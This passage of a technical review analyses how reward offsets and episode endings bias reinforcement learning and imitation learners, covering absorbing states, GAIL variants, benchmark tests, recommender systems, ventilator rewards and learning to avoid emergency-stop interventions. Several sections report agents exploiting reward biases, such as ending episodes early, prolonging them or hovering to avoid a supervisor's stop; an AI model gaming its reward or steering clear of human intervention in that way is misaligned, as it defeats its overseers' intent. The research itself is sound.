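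The expert data limit what the correction can do here. Kim and colleagues cut about 100,000 short trajectories from 1,800 complete flights, and they list the resulting incomplete episodes among the method's weaknesses. A trajectory cut off mid-flight is truncated, and an algorithm can learn how the expert's episodes end only from recordings that include the end.

Scherer and colleagues, who fine-tune large robot policies, go back to subtracting the maximum reward. For the policy fitted to the demonstrations, their log-ratio reward averages $\alpha$ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the average is never negative. A penalty for departing from the uniform policy would cancel this average, but their method penalises departure from the fitted policy. If rewards stop when the episode ends, a robot that copies the demonstrations well would collect more reward by delaying success.

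When the simulator flags success, the robot enters an absorbing state. Instead of learning a reward for that state, the method can subtract the maximum reward from every reward so that none is positive. This deliberately favours ending episodes early, which is safe as long as success is the only way to do so. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the same bias would encourage the robot to drop it.

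### One absorbing state for success and failure

Jena and colleagues object that Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses the same absorbing state for all the ways an imitator can end an episode. One of their test environments is a room with four doors of different colours. Opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. They argue that if most of the return comes from the absorbing state, the imitator may not learn to prefer the red door.

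The discriminator still scores the step that leads into the absorbing state, and it can score opening a blue door low because the expert never does it. At any given moment, the absorbing state adds the same amount to both endings, so the red door keeps its full advantage for an agent that could open either one now. The correction can fail when the red door is farther away. Suppose the expert needs 10 steps and the imitator's episodes average 80. The logit of the absorbing state is then $\log(81/11)\approx2$. Let ordinary steps score 0, opening the red door 2 and opening a wrong door −10. Subtracting the absorbing state's score from each gives −2 for every further step, 0 for the red door and −12 for a wrong door. An imitator standing at a wrong door therefore scores higher by opening it if the red one is seven or more steps away.

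Retraining the discriminator counteracts early endings. If wrong doors bring the average length down to 3 steps, the logit falls to $\log(4/11)\approx-1$, and ending early now loses reward. But this feedback depends only on the average length. An imitator that mixes quick failures with slow successes can match the expert's average exactly, and then only the single score for the last step can distinguish the failures from the successes.

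That score may be inadequate when the discriminator receives only states and no actions, as some do in the study by Orsini and colleagues. Redirecting the last transition replaces the real final state with the absorbing one, so such a discriminator never receives the opened door as input. Keeping the real final state as an ordinary step before the absorbing state would restore that information.

LS-IQ is less exposed to the objection because it assigns the value to the transition, so an ending that the expert never produces has a value of −200 regardless of episode length. Another solution would be to use a separate indicator for each kind of ending, so that the expert's data contain only the indicator for the successful one. The invariance proof still holds if an offset applies to every absorbing state, but somebody has to label the endings.

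### Changing the environment, and the speed of learning

Jena and colleagues also note that the original implementation wraps the environment in extra code to add the absorbing state, which may be impossible if the environment cannot be modified or is a real machine. The published algorithm avoids this by editing records after each episode, so the robot never has to act in the absorbing state. It still requires a reliable termination flag for both the expert's and the imitator's recordings, and networks that accept the additional input.

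Jena and colleagues also worry that the correction slows learning, because the imitator must match the expert in one more state. That state accounts for one transition in 11 when episodes last 10 steps, but only one in 1,001 when they last 1,000. They call the original efficiency comparison unfair because it set a method that reuses old data against methods that do not, and they built a version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic that learns only from fresh data. This tests the correction more fairly, but it handicaps the algorithm by removing the replay buffer, which lets the critic train on the same few absorbing transitions many times.

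### Fixed lengths and neutral rewards

Episodes of fixed length need no learned absorbing reward. The simplest way to get them is to let the simulation continue after the agent reaches the goal or falls. The discriminator then scores real states, such as standing at the goal or lying on the floor, so success and failure stay distinct. But the demonstrations must also continue past the end of the task, which is impossible in some cases, such as when a drone hits a tree.

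Padding short episodes with the absorbing state up to a time limit $L$ avoids this. The absorbing reward is then added $L-T$ times, so its total stays finite even without discounting. But padding brings back the shared absorbing state, and the critic needs the remaining time as an input.

The neutral reward that Jena and colleagues recommend requires no change to the data and does not merge different endings, but it starts out negative.

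The algorithm in Kostrikov and colleagues' paper combines this neutral reward with the absorbing state. The combination matters most for an untrained imitator. In the earlier example of a walking robot with $D=0.1$ at every step, staying upright for 100 steps returned −139 and falling at once returned −10. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state also scores −10 per step. Falling at once then becomes the worse option, returning −1,000, compared with about −505 for staying upright for 100 steps before falling.

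## What controlled experiments on imitation learners found

A constant reward is the simplest test of these biases because it consists only of an offset. If an imitator learns a task from a constant reward, the rest of the learning signal must have come from how episodes end.

### Learning from a constant

In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues tested a constant reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They used no demonstrations and fixed the discriminator's output $D$ at 0.5, so the reward $-\log(1-D)$ was 0.69 at every step. The robot scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. Hopper's own scoring gives 1 point for each step upright, plus points for moving forward, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that stood still until time ran out would also score about 1,000.

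The constant reward even beat *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions by supervised learning. But Kostrikov and colleagues had kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder, and they note that cloning is competitive with GAIL on full demonstrations.

In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) repeated the test with positive and negative constants, using ten seeds. Their method clones the expert's policy, derives a reward from the clone, and then improves the policy by reinforcement learning. They replaced the derived reward with +1 per step on walking robots and −1 per step on robot-arm tasks that end in success. The constant was enough for Hopper and for lifting a block. It failed on the harder tasks, the two-legged Walker and fitting a square nut over a peg, even though every run started from a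 cloned policy and so still used the demonstrations.

For the arm tasks, Watson and colleagues also kept their own derived reward negative. Scherer and colleagues, who use the same reward, give the ceiling that the method subtracts:

$$
r(s,a)\le-\tfrac12\log\big(\pi\sigma_{\min}^2/2\big)+\tilde c.
$$

Here $\pi$ is the number 3.14, $\sigma_{\min}^2$ is a small amount added to the variance that the policy predicts for its actions, and $\tilde c$ depends on a numerical limit on those actions. Without a minimum variance, the policy's variance could shrink towards zero, its log-likelihood could grow without limit, and the reward would have no upper bound. Dividing $\sigma_{\min}^2$ by ten raises the bound by 1.15, so the method subtracts 1.15 more from the reward at every step, which adds to the pressure to finish early.

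### Changing the sign on small grids

Jena and colleagues compared reward formulas in 2020 on five tasks from Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds:

- In Empty, the agent walks to a goal square.
- In DoorKey, it must fetch a key and unlock a door before it can reach the goal.
- In GoToDoor, the room with four doors, only opening the red one counts as success.
- In RedBlueDoors, it must open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode in either case.
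- In DistShift, it must cross a room to the goal. Touching lava also ends the episode.

They collected 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each and trained every imitator with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns only from fresh data. The table gives the share of successful episodes, from 20 episodes for each of three seeds:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
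|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\log D$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Absorbing-state method | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit, as survival bias predicts. With a constant reward of −0.69, the agent solved Empty every time without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal is the only way to end that task. It never solved RedBlueDoors, where the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door straight away. In GoToDoor, the nearest door is red a quarter of the time, which matches the 0.25 success rate the paper's text gives for the constant reward, although its table gives 0.38.

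The trained $\log D$ did much better than the constant with the same sign on every task except Empty, so the imitator did learn something from the discriminator. The two-signed reward did best overall, but only by a small margin over $\log D$. Out of 60 episodes on each task, the two-signed reward succeeded in about 58 on GoToDoor, 55 on RedBlueDoors and 58 on DistShift, compared with about 56, 50 and 51 for $\log D$. One weaker policy among the three could account for any of these gaps.

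The absorbing-state method scored 0.26 on GoToDoor, about what an agent would score by opening a door at random. The method also fell behind on DoorKey, which has only one ending, so confusion between different endings cannot fully explain its weaker results.

### A negative reward in simulated traffic

The grid results favour the two-signed reward, but its average is negative while the discriminator can recognise the imitator. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, trained simulated drivers with this reward on drone recordings of real traffic. A vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. They report that the negative average often drives agents to end their episodes as fast as possible.

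Their earlier method added 5 to every reward. The new one recalculates the offset in each round of training $n$:

$$
c(n)=r_{\text{target}}-r_{\text{mean}}(n).
$$

This keeps the average reward at the chosen target. With a fixed offset, a more accurate discriminator lowers the average and gives the driver less reason to avoid a crash.

Konstantinidis and colleagues trained the same network with each offset, using seven seeds. The table gives the share of vehicles that collided with another vehicle, and the distance between the simulated and the real road user after ten seconds:

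| Recordings | Collisions, fixed offset | Collisions, adaptive offset | Error, fixed offset | Error, adaptive offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScenario | 1.09% | 0.67% | 7.86 m | 7.79 m |
| INTERACTION | 1.38% | 0.70% | 8.51 m | 9.05 m |
| Trained on DeepScenario, tested on INTERACTION | 5.54% | 3.24% | 16.05 m | 14.44 m |

Collisions fell in all three comparisons. On INTERACTION, position error rose by 0.54 metres, about 2.4 standard errors, so the safer drivers there were also less realistic.

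The comparison does not show that adapting the offset caused the improvement, because the adaptive version also had a much stronger incentive to survive. Adding a fixed offset of 5 to a negative average reward leaves an average below 5, whereas the adaptive targets were 9 for DeepScenario and 33 for INTERACTION. At the discount factor of 0.95, an average reward of 9 per step gives a discounted total of 166 over a full scenario of 50 steps, but only 41 if the driver crashes after five.

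Konstantinidis and colleagues tried 20 targets between 1 and 39, with five seeds each. Higher targets generally made the driving safer, and at first more accurate too. Above a certain target (9 on DeepScenario), the position error rose again as the drivers began to favour safety over realism. These results seem to conflict with the paper's claim that a fixed offset encourages survival without altering the best behaviour with respect to the discriminator.

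### Opposite biases under one name

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tasks that isolate the bias. In both, the agent moves back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, and it can end the episode early by leaving from the second state. EarlyTerm+ gives +1 per step, so the best policy is to stay. EarlyTerm− gives −1 per step, so the best policy is to leave at the first chance.

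They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 1. A random policy lasts 3.875 steps on average, an agent that leaves at the first chance lasts 2, and one that never leaves lasts 10. A completely biased imitator would therefore score as follows:

| Behaviour | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| Always leaves at the first chance | −0.31 | 1 |
| Never leaves | 1 | −3.27 |

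The published charts cut off scores below −1.

Freire and colleagues tested three public implementations of GAIL, with 15 seeds and 500,000 training steps each. The versions in the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A version by Justin Fu, who also led the work on AIRL, did the reverse, matching the expert only on EarlyTerm−. Each imitator also had 500,000 steps of expert data, so a shortage of demonstrations cannot explain the failures. Two research groups reporting results for "GAIL" may therefore have tested algorithms with opposite biases.

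An algorithm that learns from preferences also failed these tests, with scores that ranged from random to expert level between runs. Freire and colleagues explain that the implementation compares clips of equal length without accounting for early endings. This leaves the sign of the reward undetermined, so the agent keeps whatever reward its network started with.

The tests use three states and mostly default settings. They show the direction of a bias, but not how much it matters in a larger task, where differences between rewards may outweigh it.

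### Testing the absorbing-state correction

Kostrikov and colleagues tested their correction on two tasks with a simulated robot arm and three blocks. In one, the gripper had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With $-\log(1-D)$ and no absorbing state, the imitator failed completely, while the full algorithm quickly learned both tasks. The paper's pseudocode uses the two-signed reward, so this comparison may have changed the reward formula as well as the treatment of episode endings.

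A second comparison used the AIRL discriminator throughout and only switched the learned absorbing reward on or off. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that rewards without the positive bias also need this correction, because agents may otherwise end episodes early to avoid penalties.

The largest study is the 2021 sweep by Orsini and colleagues, who trained over 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstration source. They drew dozens of settings at random for each agent, including the reward formula, the learning algorithm and whether to use an absorbing state. They compared options by the 95th percentile score of the agents using each one, which estimates what a researcher could achieve by trying about 13 random configurations. Each agent's score averages its performance over all of training, so it also favours fast learners.

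In five of the ten combinations, episodes vary in length and longer ones go with better behaviour. Four involve walking or hopping robots, whose episodes end when the robot falls, and the fifth involves a robot hand that turns a pen, whose episode ends if it drops the pen. On these five, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas when there was no absorbing state, but adding one removed its advantage. Orsini and colleagues infer that, without an absorbing state, the reward's bias drives much of the learning.

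With the absorbing state, the two-signed reward did best whenever the demonstrations came from a trained program, and $\log D$ was only slightly worse. The FAIRL formula did much worse than the others in the first round, especially with algorithms that reuse old data. Capping the rewards improved its results considerably, which suggests that its exponential produced extreme values.

The ranking changed when a robot hand learned to open a door or hammer a nail from human demonstrations, with $-\log(1-D)$ doing best. Survival bias is an unlikely explanation, because the imitator's episodes in these tasks always last 200 steps. The human demonstrators stopped whenever they considered the task done, so the imitator may be unable to match their behaviour exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that $-\log(1-D)$ is less affected by this mismatch because the measure of distance it is based on has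 an upper limit. They had human data for only these two tasks.

In 2023, Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the correction in methods that learn values without a discriminator. In a small example, a moving point had to reach a green area, and entering a red area ended the episode. The expert never entered the red area. The agent did not reach the goal consistently when terminal states had a value of zero, as in IQ-Learn, but it solved the task when they had the value from LS-IQ.

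A larger test used Humanoid, a simulated robot with a human shape, and removed two features one after the other:

| Absorbing-state value | Limits on the critic's targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The robot learned the task |
| No | Yes | Some seeds failed |
| No | No | Value estimates exploded and scores varied widely |

Without the absorbing-state value, transitions that ended the episode had an average value between −2 and −6, instead of −200. In the failed runs, ordinary transitions had a similar or lower average value, so falling looked no worse than carrying on.

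Al-Hafez and colleagues chose Humanoid because Walker and Hopper were too easy to show the effect, and because HalfCheetah and Ant rarely or never end early. They therefore tested the correction where it was most likely to matter. In their comparisons on standard tasks, with 1 to 25 demonstrations and five seeds, LS-IQ matched or beat the competing methods. These results are weaker evidence about absorbing states, because LS-IQ also uses fixed targets for the expert's steps, and those targets alone improved performance significantly.

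### Why the correction looks crucial in one study and weak in another

Orsini and colleagues call an explicit absorbing state "crucial" when episodes vary in length, but on Jena and colleagues' grids both $\log D$ and the two-signed reward did at least as well without one. The most important difference between the two studies is probably what an early ending means. In all five variable-length combinations in Orsini and colleagues' sweep, an early ending is a failure. A good expert rarely falls, so nearly all the absorbing transitions come from the imitator, and the discriminator gives the absorbing state a low score. This gives the imitator a clear incentive to stay upright.

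On the grids, every successful expert episode ends. Once the imitator's episodes also end after about ten steps, the absorbing state is equally common in both sets of data and its logit is close to zero. It then contains no information about which door the agent opened. The correction worked on the robot-arm tasks, which fits this explanation because those tasks reward the imitator for reaching a single kind of ending. The absorbing-state method's success in every run on Empty fits it too.

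DoorKey also has a single ending, so something else must explain its success rate of 0.83. The learning algorithm may be the reason. Three of the four algorithms in the sweep reuse old data, whereas Jena and colleagues' version does not. They found that it learned more slowly than the other methods and suggest that the absorbing state's reward was unstable. The studies also used different measures. The sweep reported a 95th percentile over many random settings, which shows how well a method can do after tuning but doesn't reflect the configurations that fail. Jena and colleagues averaged over three seeds, so their result includes every failure.

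How to interpret the absorbing-state result also depends on the reward formula, which Jena and colleagues' table does not give for that method. If their version used $-\log(1-D)$, it should be compared with the table's first row, and the correction raised success on RedBlueDoors from 0.00 to 0.70. If it used the two-signed reward, it should be compared with the last row, and the correction lowered success from 0.91 to 0.70. Running each formula on GoToDoor with and without the correction, using an algorithm that reuses old data, would separate these explanations.

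### Endings that give the task away

The constant-reward results also raise a problem for benchmarks that end the episode when the agent succeeds or fails. An algorithm whose reward bias suits the environment can score well on them without learning much from the expert.

This effect can be large in Humanoid. Watson and colleagues point out that a walking Humanoid earns roughly 9,000 points, of which about 5,000 are a bonus for staying upright. The expert in Al-Hafez and colleagues' experiments scored 6,233. If the same bonus applies, a robot that stood still for a whole episode would reach about 80 per cent of the expert's score.

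Recorded data can reveal the task in the same way. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a grid world in which the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. The algorithm learned from a fixed set of recordings. Each recording stopped early if the agent touched lava and otherwise continued to the time limit. An agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest recordings were also the most successful. The algorithm was pessimistic about anything the recordings did not cover, so it favoured behaviour from long recordings. It learned to behave well even when the experimenters gave it the wrong rewards.

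One solution is to remove the endings. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that endings such as falling over revealed information about the task even when the agent could not observe the reward. The experiments replaced these endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from feedback. In Atari games, the software still restarted the game after a loss but no longer told the agent that a life or an episode had ended, so the agent experienced play as one continuous episode. Removing the endings also makes an unknown constant in the learned reward harmless.

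Another solution lets the agent decide when to stop. BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, normally ends an episode when the agent solves the task. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) considers running every episode to the step limit instead, but calls this naive. The experimenters added a special "Done" action to the end of every demonstration and ended an episode when the imitator chose that action. Training became significantly faster because the imitator completed more episodes in the same number of steps. Solving the task no longer ends the episode, but the agent still controls the episode's length, so a biased reward could still lead it to choose "Done" too early or not at all. Jena and colleagues disabled the same action in their grids to study only endings imposed by the environment.

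Freire and colleagues published their tasks in seals, a suite of environments for testing reward-learning and imitation algorithms. It also contains versions of standard locomotion tasks, including Hopper and Humanoid, in which falling over does not end the episode. In these versions a constant reward gives every policy the same return, so an imitator with its discriminator fixed at 0.5 has nothing to learn from, and a good score must come from the demonstrations. For the same reason, fixed-length tasks cannot test whether an algorithm handles endings correctly, so a developer whose imitator will work in tasks that can end early also needs tests like EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−.

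## Offsets and episode length in applied reinforcement learning

Engineers who write a reward by hand choose its offset, but many notice its effect only when episodes become too long or too short. The cause can be hard to diagnose because an offset acts in two ways. It can change which policy is best, but only if the agent can influence episode length. In any task, it can also change how an algorithm searches without changing the best policy, for instance by making untried actions look better than they are.

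### Recommendation paths that grew to the limit

In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender system to lead users gradually towards an item outside their usual taste. To interest a science-fiction fan in a comedy, the system might first suggest films that combine the two genres. It picks items one at a time and decides when to stop, up to a limit of ten. A separate model, trained on real users' histories, estimates how likely the user is to accept each item.

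One reward, $R$, is the increase in the log probability that the user accepts the target. It splits into one gain per item:

$$
r_t=R(i_1,\dots,i_t)-R(i_1,\dots,i_{t-1}).
$$

The average gain was positive. With this reward and with each of two others, the system's paths approached the ten-item limit within a few hundred updates, and it recommended nearly the same path to everyone. This happened on both data sets, with results averaged over five repeats.

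Hou and colleagues prove that paths must lengthen in a simplified model where the system's only decision is whether to stop. If each item adds the same gain $\mu$, stopping with probability 0.5 after each item earns about $2\mu$ on average, and never stopping earns $10\mu$. The longest path in this model is the best one, so the proof does not show that training missed a better path.

In the full task, too, a longer path may deserve its higher reward, because the gains add up to the user's final interest in the target. Hou and colleagues accept that the best paths may be long, but they object that the agent learns to extend paths before it learns to choose items, and then gets stuck. The results on Amazon-Book, a data set of book purchases and reviews, support this. Subtracting the average gain from each reward improved all three measures that made up the original reward. The target's predicted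 probability of acceptance rose about 20-fold with the subtraction and 6.6-fold without it. Training on the original reward had therefore failed to find the policy that maximises that reward.

The subtraction adapts *reward centring*, which suits tasks that never end, where a constant offset is harmless. With centring, the network can learn the small differences between actions without also having to learn a much larger amount common to all states. But this recommender chooses when to stop, so centring penalises longer episodes, and another item is worth adding only if it is expected to gain more than the average that was subtracted.

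Hou and colleagues estimate this average during the first round of training, then keep it fixed and use it for all positions in the path. As the system learns to choose better items, its gains can exceed the fixed average, which again favours longer paths. This fits the results on MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, where the average path length grew from 1.6 items in the first round to 3.8 in the tenth.

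They also tried choosing the offset by hand, on one data set with one reward. They divided each gain by its standard deviation and subtracted a constant between 0 and 1:

| Amount subtracted | Path length in the first ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | about 10 |
| 0.6 | unstable |
| 0.8 | about 1 |
| 1.0 | close to 0 |
| Estimated average | 3 to 4 |

The estimated average is itself a constant after the first round. If $m$ is the average gain and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, then $(r-m)/\sigma=r/\sigma-m/\sigma$, which is the hand-tuned formula with $m/\sigma$ subtracted. Centring helps here by finding a suitable constant from data, in a range where an error of 0.2 can ruin the result.

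Path length also depended on the training method. On MovieLens-1M, Hou and colleagues used the same centred reward with five methods that estimated the direction of improvement differently. After ten rounds, the average path had 1.5 items with REINFORCE, the simplest method, and 10 with GRPO, which compares each path's total reward with the average for the same user and target. The other three methods gave between 3.8 and 5.3. Because the reward was the same for all five, these differences come from learning and not from a change in the best policy.

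### Ending the episode at every intervention

An episode can also end because a person stops it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied robots whose supervisor can only press an emergency stop. The supervisors in their experiments were simulated. The learner starts from an existing policy $\pi_0$, receives −1 when the supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise, and pays a penalty for departing from $\pi_0$:

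$$
\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(-e_t-\omega\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].
$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one test on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land safely, Pronovost and colleagues removed the −1 but still ended the episode at every intervention. The learner then had no reason to depart from $\pi_0$, but it still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate at landing collapsed. They explain that a policy cannot collect later rewards once the episode has ended.

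That explanation works only if the later rewards are positive, but with the −1 removed, no term in the objective above can exceed zero. Copying $\pi_0$ exactly gives a return of zero whether or not an intervention ends the episode, so $\pi_0$ should remain optimal. The implementation must therefore have made continuing look better than stopping.

The entropy coefficient is one possible cause. The algorithm splits the penalty into a reward of $\omega\log\pi_0(a|s)$ and an entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha$. For a learner that copies $\pi_0$, the sum of these terms averages $(\alpha-\omega)\mathcal H(\pi_0)$ per step, which is zero only if $\alpha=\omega$. The derivation assumes $\alpha=\omega$, but the settings listed for Lunar Lander adjust $\alpha$ automatically. If every other reward is zero, even a small positive sum would favour long episodes.

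The fix was to treat an intervention as truncation, so that it carries a penalty of 1 but does not otherwise change the estimated future reward. A constant reward offset can still change behaviour, because the spacecraft can end the episode by landing or crashing.

RLIF, an earlier method without the penalty for leaving $\pi_0$, shows the remaining problem. When the simulated supervisor intervened only if the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground, RLIF learned to stay away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete objective, since hovering and landing both avoid interventions. A positive entropy bonus would make hovering score higher than landing.

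Truncation also cannot restore the experience that an intervention cuts off. When false alarms were frequent enough to interrupt 99 per cent of episodes of normal length, the method's success rate fell from 99 to 61 per cent. When the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the steps that called for an intervention, the success rate was still 95 per cent. Missed interventions weaken the penalty, but the learner still collects experience from the rest of the episode.

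### Rewarding every hour on a ventilator

A medical reward can contain several offsets with opposing effects. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) trained policies to recommend ventilator settings in intensive care, using records of 12,572 patients divided into one-hour steps. Better settings might shorten a patient's time on the ventilator, so the policy can influence episode length.

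The reward for each hour has three parts. One measures, from 0 to 1, how many vital signs are within safe ranges. Another is a constant −1, which offsets the first part's maximum, so the two together never exceed zero. Yousuf and colleagues added this constant to stop the policy from prolonging ventilation just to collect rewards for safe vital signs. They used the usual subtraction of the maximum deliberately, to favour short episodes.

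The third part rewards *ventilator-free days*, the days within roughly the first month that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. Yousuf and colleagues gave this reward at every step rather than once at the end, because they found that the balance between a final reward and the hourly rewards was very sensitive to the final reward's weight. Discounting would also shrink a final reward, since the records average about 100 hours and, at a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 hours away keeps only 37 per cent of its value.

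They recognise that paying an outcome reward at every step usually favours longer episodes. They argue that theirs avoids the problem because it falls to zero as ventilation approaches the maximum number of days, but falling to zero at the maximum is not enough. For a patient who survives after $d$ days of ventilation, with a maximum of 30 and a weight of $w$, the undiscounted total is

$$
24\,d\,w\left(1-\frac{d}{30}\right),
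$$

which rises until day 15. At $\gamma=0.99$ per hour, the discounted total peaks at about eight days, when it is $63w$, compared with $36w$ for two days. If all vital signs stay in range, the first two parts of the reward cancel and this pull towards longer ventilation is all that remains. Otherwise, the time penalty opposes it, and the result depends on $w$.

The time penalty can also make an early death score higher than survival. A patient who dies on the ventilator and one who survives after more than 30 days of ventilation both have zero ventilator-free days, and the reward has no separate penalty for death. Suppose the first two parts of the reward add up to −0.3 per hour. Dying after one day then returns −6.4, while surviving after a little over 30 days returns about −30. Even if every vital sign were out of range on that day, the early death would return −21.4, which is still higher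 than −30. The same termination bias made a robot jump into a pit. Learning algorithms that stay close to clinicians' recorded decisions limit the danger, but they don't correct the reward's ranking of these outcomes.

The evaluation does not show whether either bias affected the recommendations. Yousuf and colleagues checked how the learned values correlated with episode length in the recorded data. The correlation was almost the same for all three rewards: −0.33 with the new reward, −0.31 with a reward based only on mortality, and −0.33 with one combining mortality and safe ranges. Correlations across past patients also reflect how ill each patient was, so they cannot show how long ventilation would last if clinicians followed the policy.

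### A negative shift that improved learning

Some researchers add an offset on purpose to improve exploration. Nguyen and colleagues take this method, *reward shifting*, from Sun and colleagues (2022). In an endless task with $\gamma=0.99$, subtracting 3 from every reward lowers all true values by 300 without changing the best policy. A new network's value estimates start near zero, so untried actions look much better than tried ones, and the agent explores more. Adding 3 has the opposite effect and encourages the agent to repeat actions it has already tried.

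*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an agent that adjusts another algorithm while it runs. That algorithm searches for a hidden string of $n$ bits. In each round it tests about $2\lambda$ candidate strings, and the agent chooses $\lambda$. The goal is to find the string with as few tests as possible, and the reward for each round is the increase in the number of correct bits minus the number of tests.

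With this reward, the agent often settled on $\lambda=1$ and performed poorly. Subtracting 1, 3 or 5 from every reward helped, while adding the same amounts did not. For $n=100$, subtracting 3 reduced the average number of tests from 644 to 542, close to the 531 of a near-optimal policy. The shifted agent also changed its policy more during training, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as better exploration.

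But an episode ends when the algorithm finds the string or reaches a time limit, so the agent's choices affect its length. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore penalizes each extra round. This can improve the result by correcting a distortion that discounting introduces.

Suppose one policy needs 300 rounds of 2 tests and another needs 50 rounds of 10. The second is better because it uses 500 tests in total instead of 600. But at $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted costs are 190 for the first policy and 395 for the second, because most of the first policy's tests come late. Subtracting 5 from every reward raises these costs to 666 and 592, so the second policy correctly has the lower cost.

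*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025), a longer study of the same task, tests this explanation by varying the discount factor. The table gives the number of tests divided by $n$ for the best policies found. The shift is negative, and a formula sets its size from rewards collected at the start of training.

| Reward | $n=100$, $\gamma=0.99$ | $n=100$, $\gamma=1$ | $n=300$, $\gamma=0.99$ | $n=300$, $\gamma=1$ |
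|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 6.44 | 5.50 | 8.62 | 6.03 |
| Shifted | 5.44 | 5.63 | 5.99 | 6.28 |
| Near-optimal policy | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Removing the discount helped nearly as much as the shift. Without discounting, the original reward counts every test equally, so a shift can only distort it. For example, subtracting 5 from the reward in each round makes 20 rounds of 30 tests look better than 50 rounds of 10, with returns of −700 and −750, although the first option uses 100 more tests. The shifted reward performed worse at $\gamma=1$ than at $\gamma=0.99$, as this explanation predicts.

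More random exploration, by contrast, hardly helped. Nguyen and colleagues raised the share of random actions from 20 per cent to as much as 50 per cent for $n=100$. With the unshifted reward, at most 10 per cent of the policies they evaluated during training came close to a benchmark derived from theory. They conclude that random actions are too crude a way to explore, but the result also fits an agent maximising the wrong discounted total.

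A changed optimum may not be the only cause of poor performance. With the shifted reward at $n=100$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 1 made the best policies only slightly worse, but the average gap to the benchmark over all of training rose from 0.34 to 4.26. The agent still found good policies but did not keep them, which suggests that its value estimates had become unstable.

The positive shifts are less informative. A round with $\lambda=1$ incurs a penalty of about 2, so adding 3 or 5 makes its reward positive even without progress, and survival bias should then encourage the agent to prolong the search. The agents with these shifts did perform badly, but the unshifted agent already favoured $\lambda=1$.

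The best fixed shift also depended on the size of the problem. It was −3 for $n=100$ and −5 for $n=300$, where episodes are longer and discounting removes more of the total penalty. In their first paper, Nguyen and colleagues therefore set the shift to −0.2 times the absolute median reward from 10,000 random steps. They chose the factor 0.2 by looking at results for $n$ up to 300, then tried the rule on larger problems. It needed 7 per cent fewer tests than the theory-derived benchmark at $n=500$, but only 0.3 per cent fewer at $n=2{,}000$.

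### Separating a changed goal from changed learning

An experiment can separate the two effects by controlling the value after the end of the episode and the network's initial estimates. For a shift of −3 at $\gamma=0.99$, the useful comparisons are:

| Shift per step | Value after the end | Initial estimates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | Changes the goal and encourages exploration |
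| −3 | −300 | 0 | Encourages exploration only |
| −3 | 0 | −300 | Changes the goal without encouraging exploration |

In the second row, the shift continues after the episode ends, so the best policy stays the same. In the third row, the initial estimates are as low as the shift alone could make the true values, so the shift no longer makes untried actions look attractive. If the second version matched the first on the bit-string task, exploration would be enough to explain the improvement, but if only the third matched it, the changed goal would be the better explanation.

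Running more seeds cannot replace such a comparison, because every run of the first row would contain both effects. The applied studies mostly used five to ten runs per setting, which is enough to detect a change as large as a path growing from 1.5 items to 10. That number is less reliable for choosing between shifts of −3 and −5 at $n=100$, where the agents needed 5.42 and 5.52 tests per bit.
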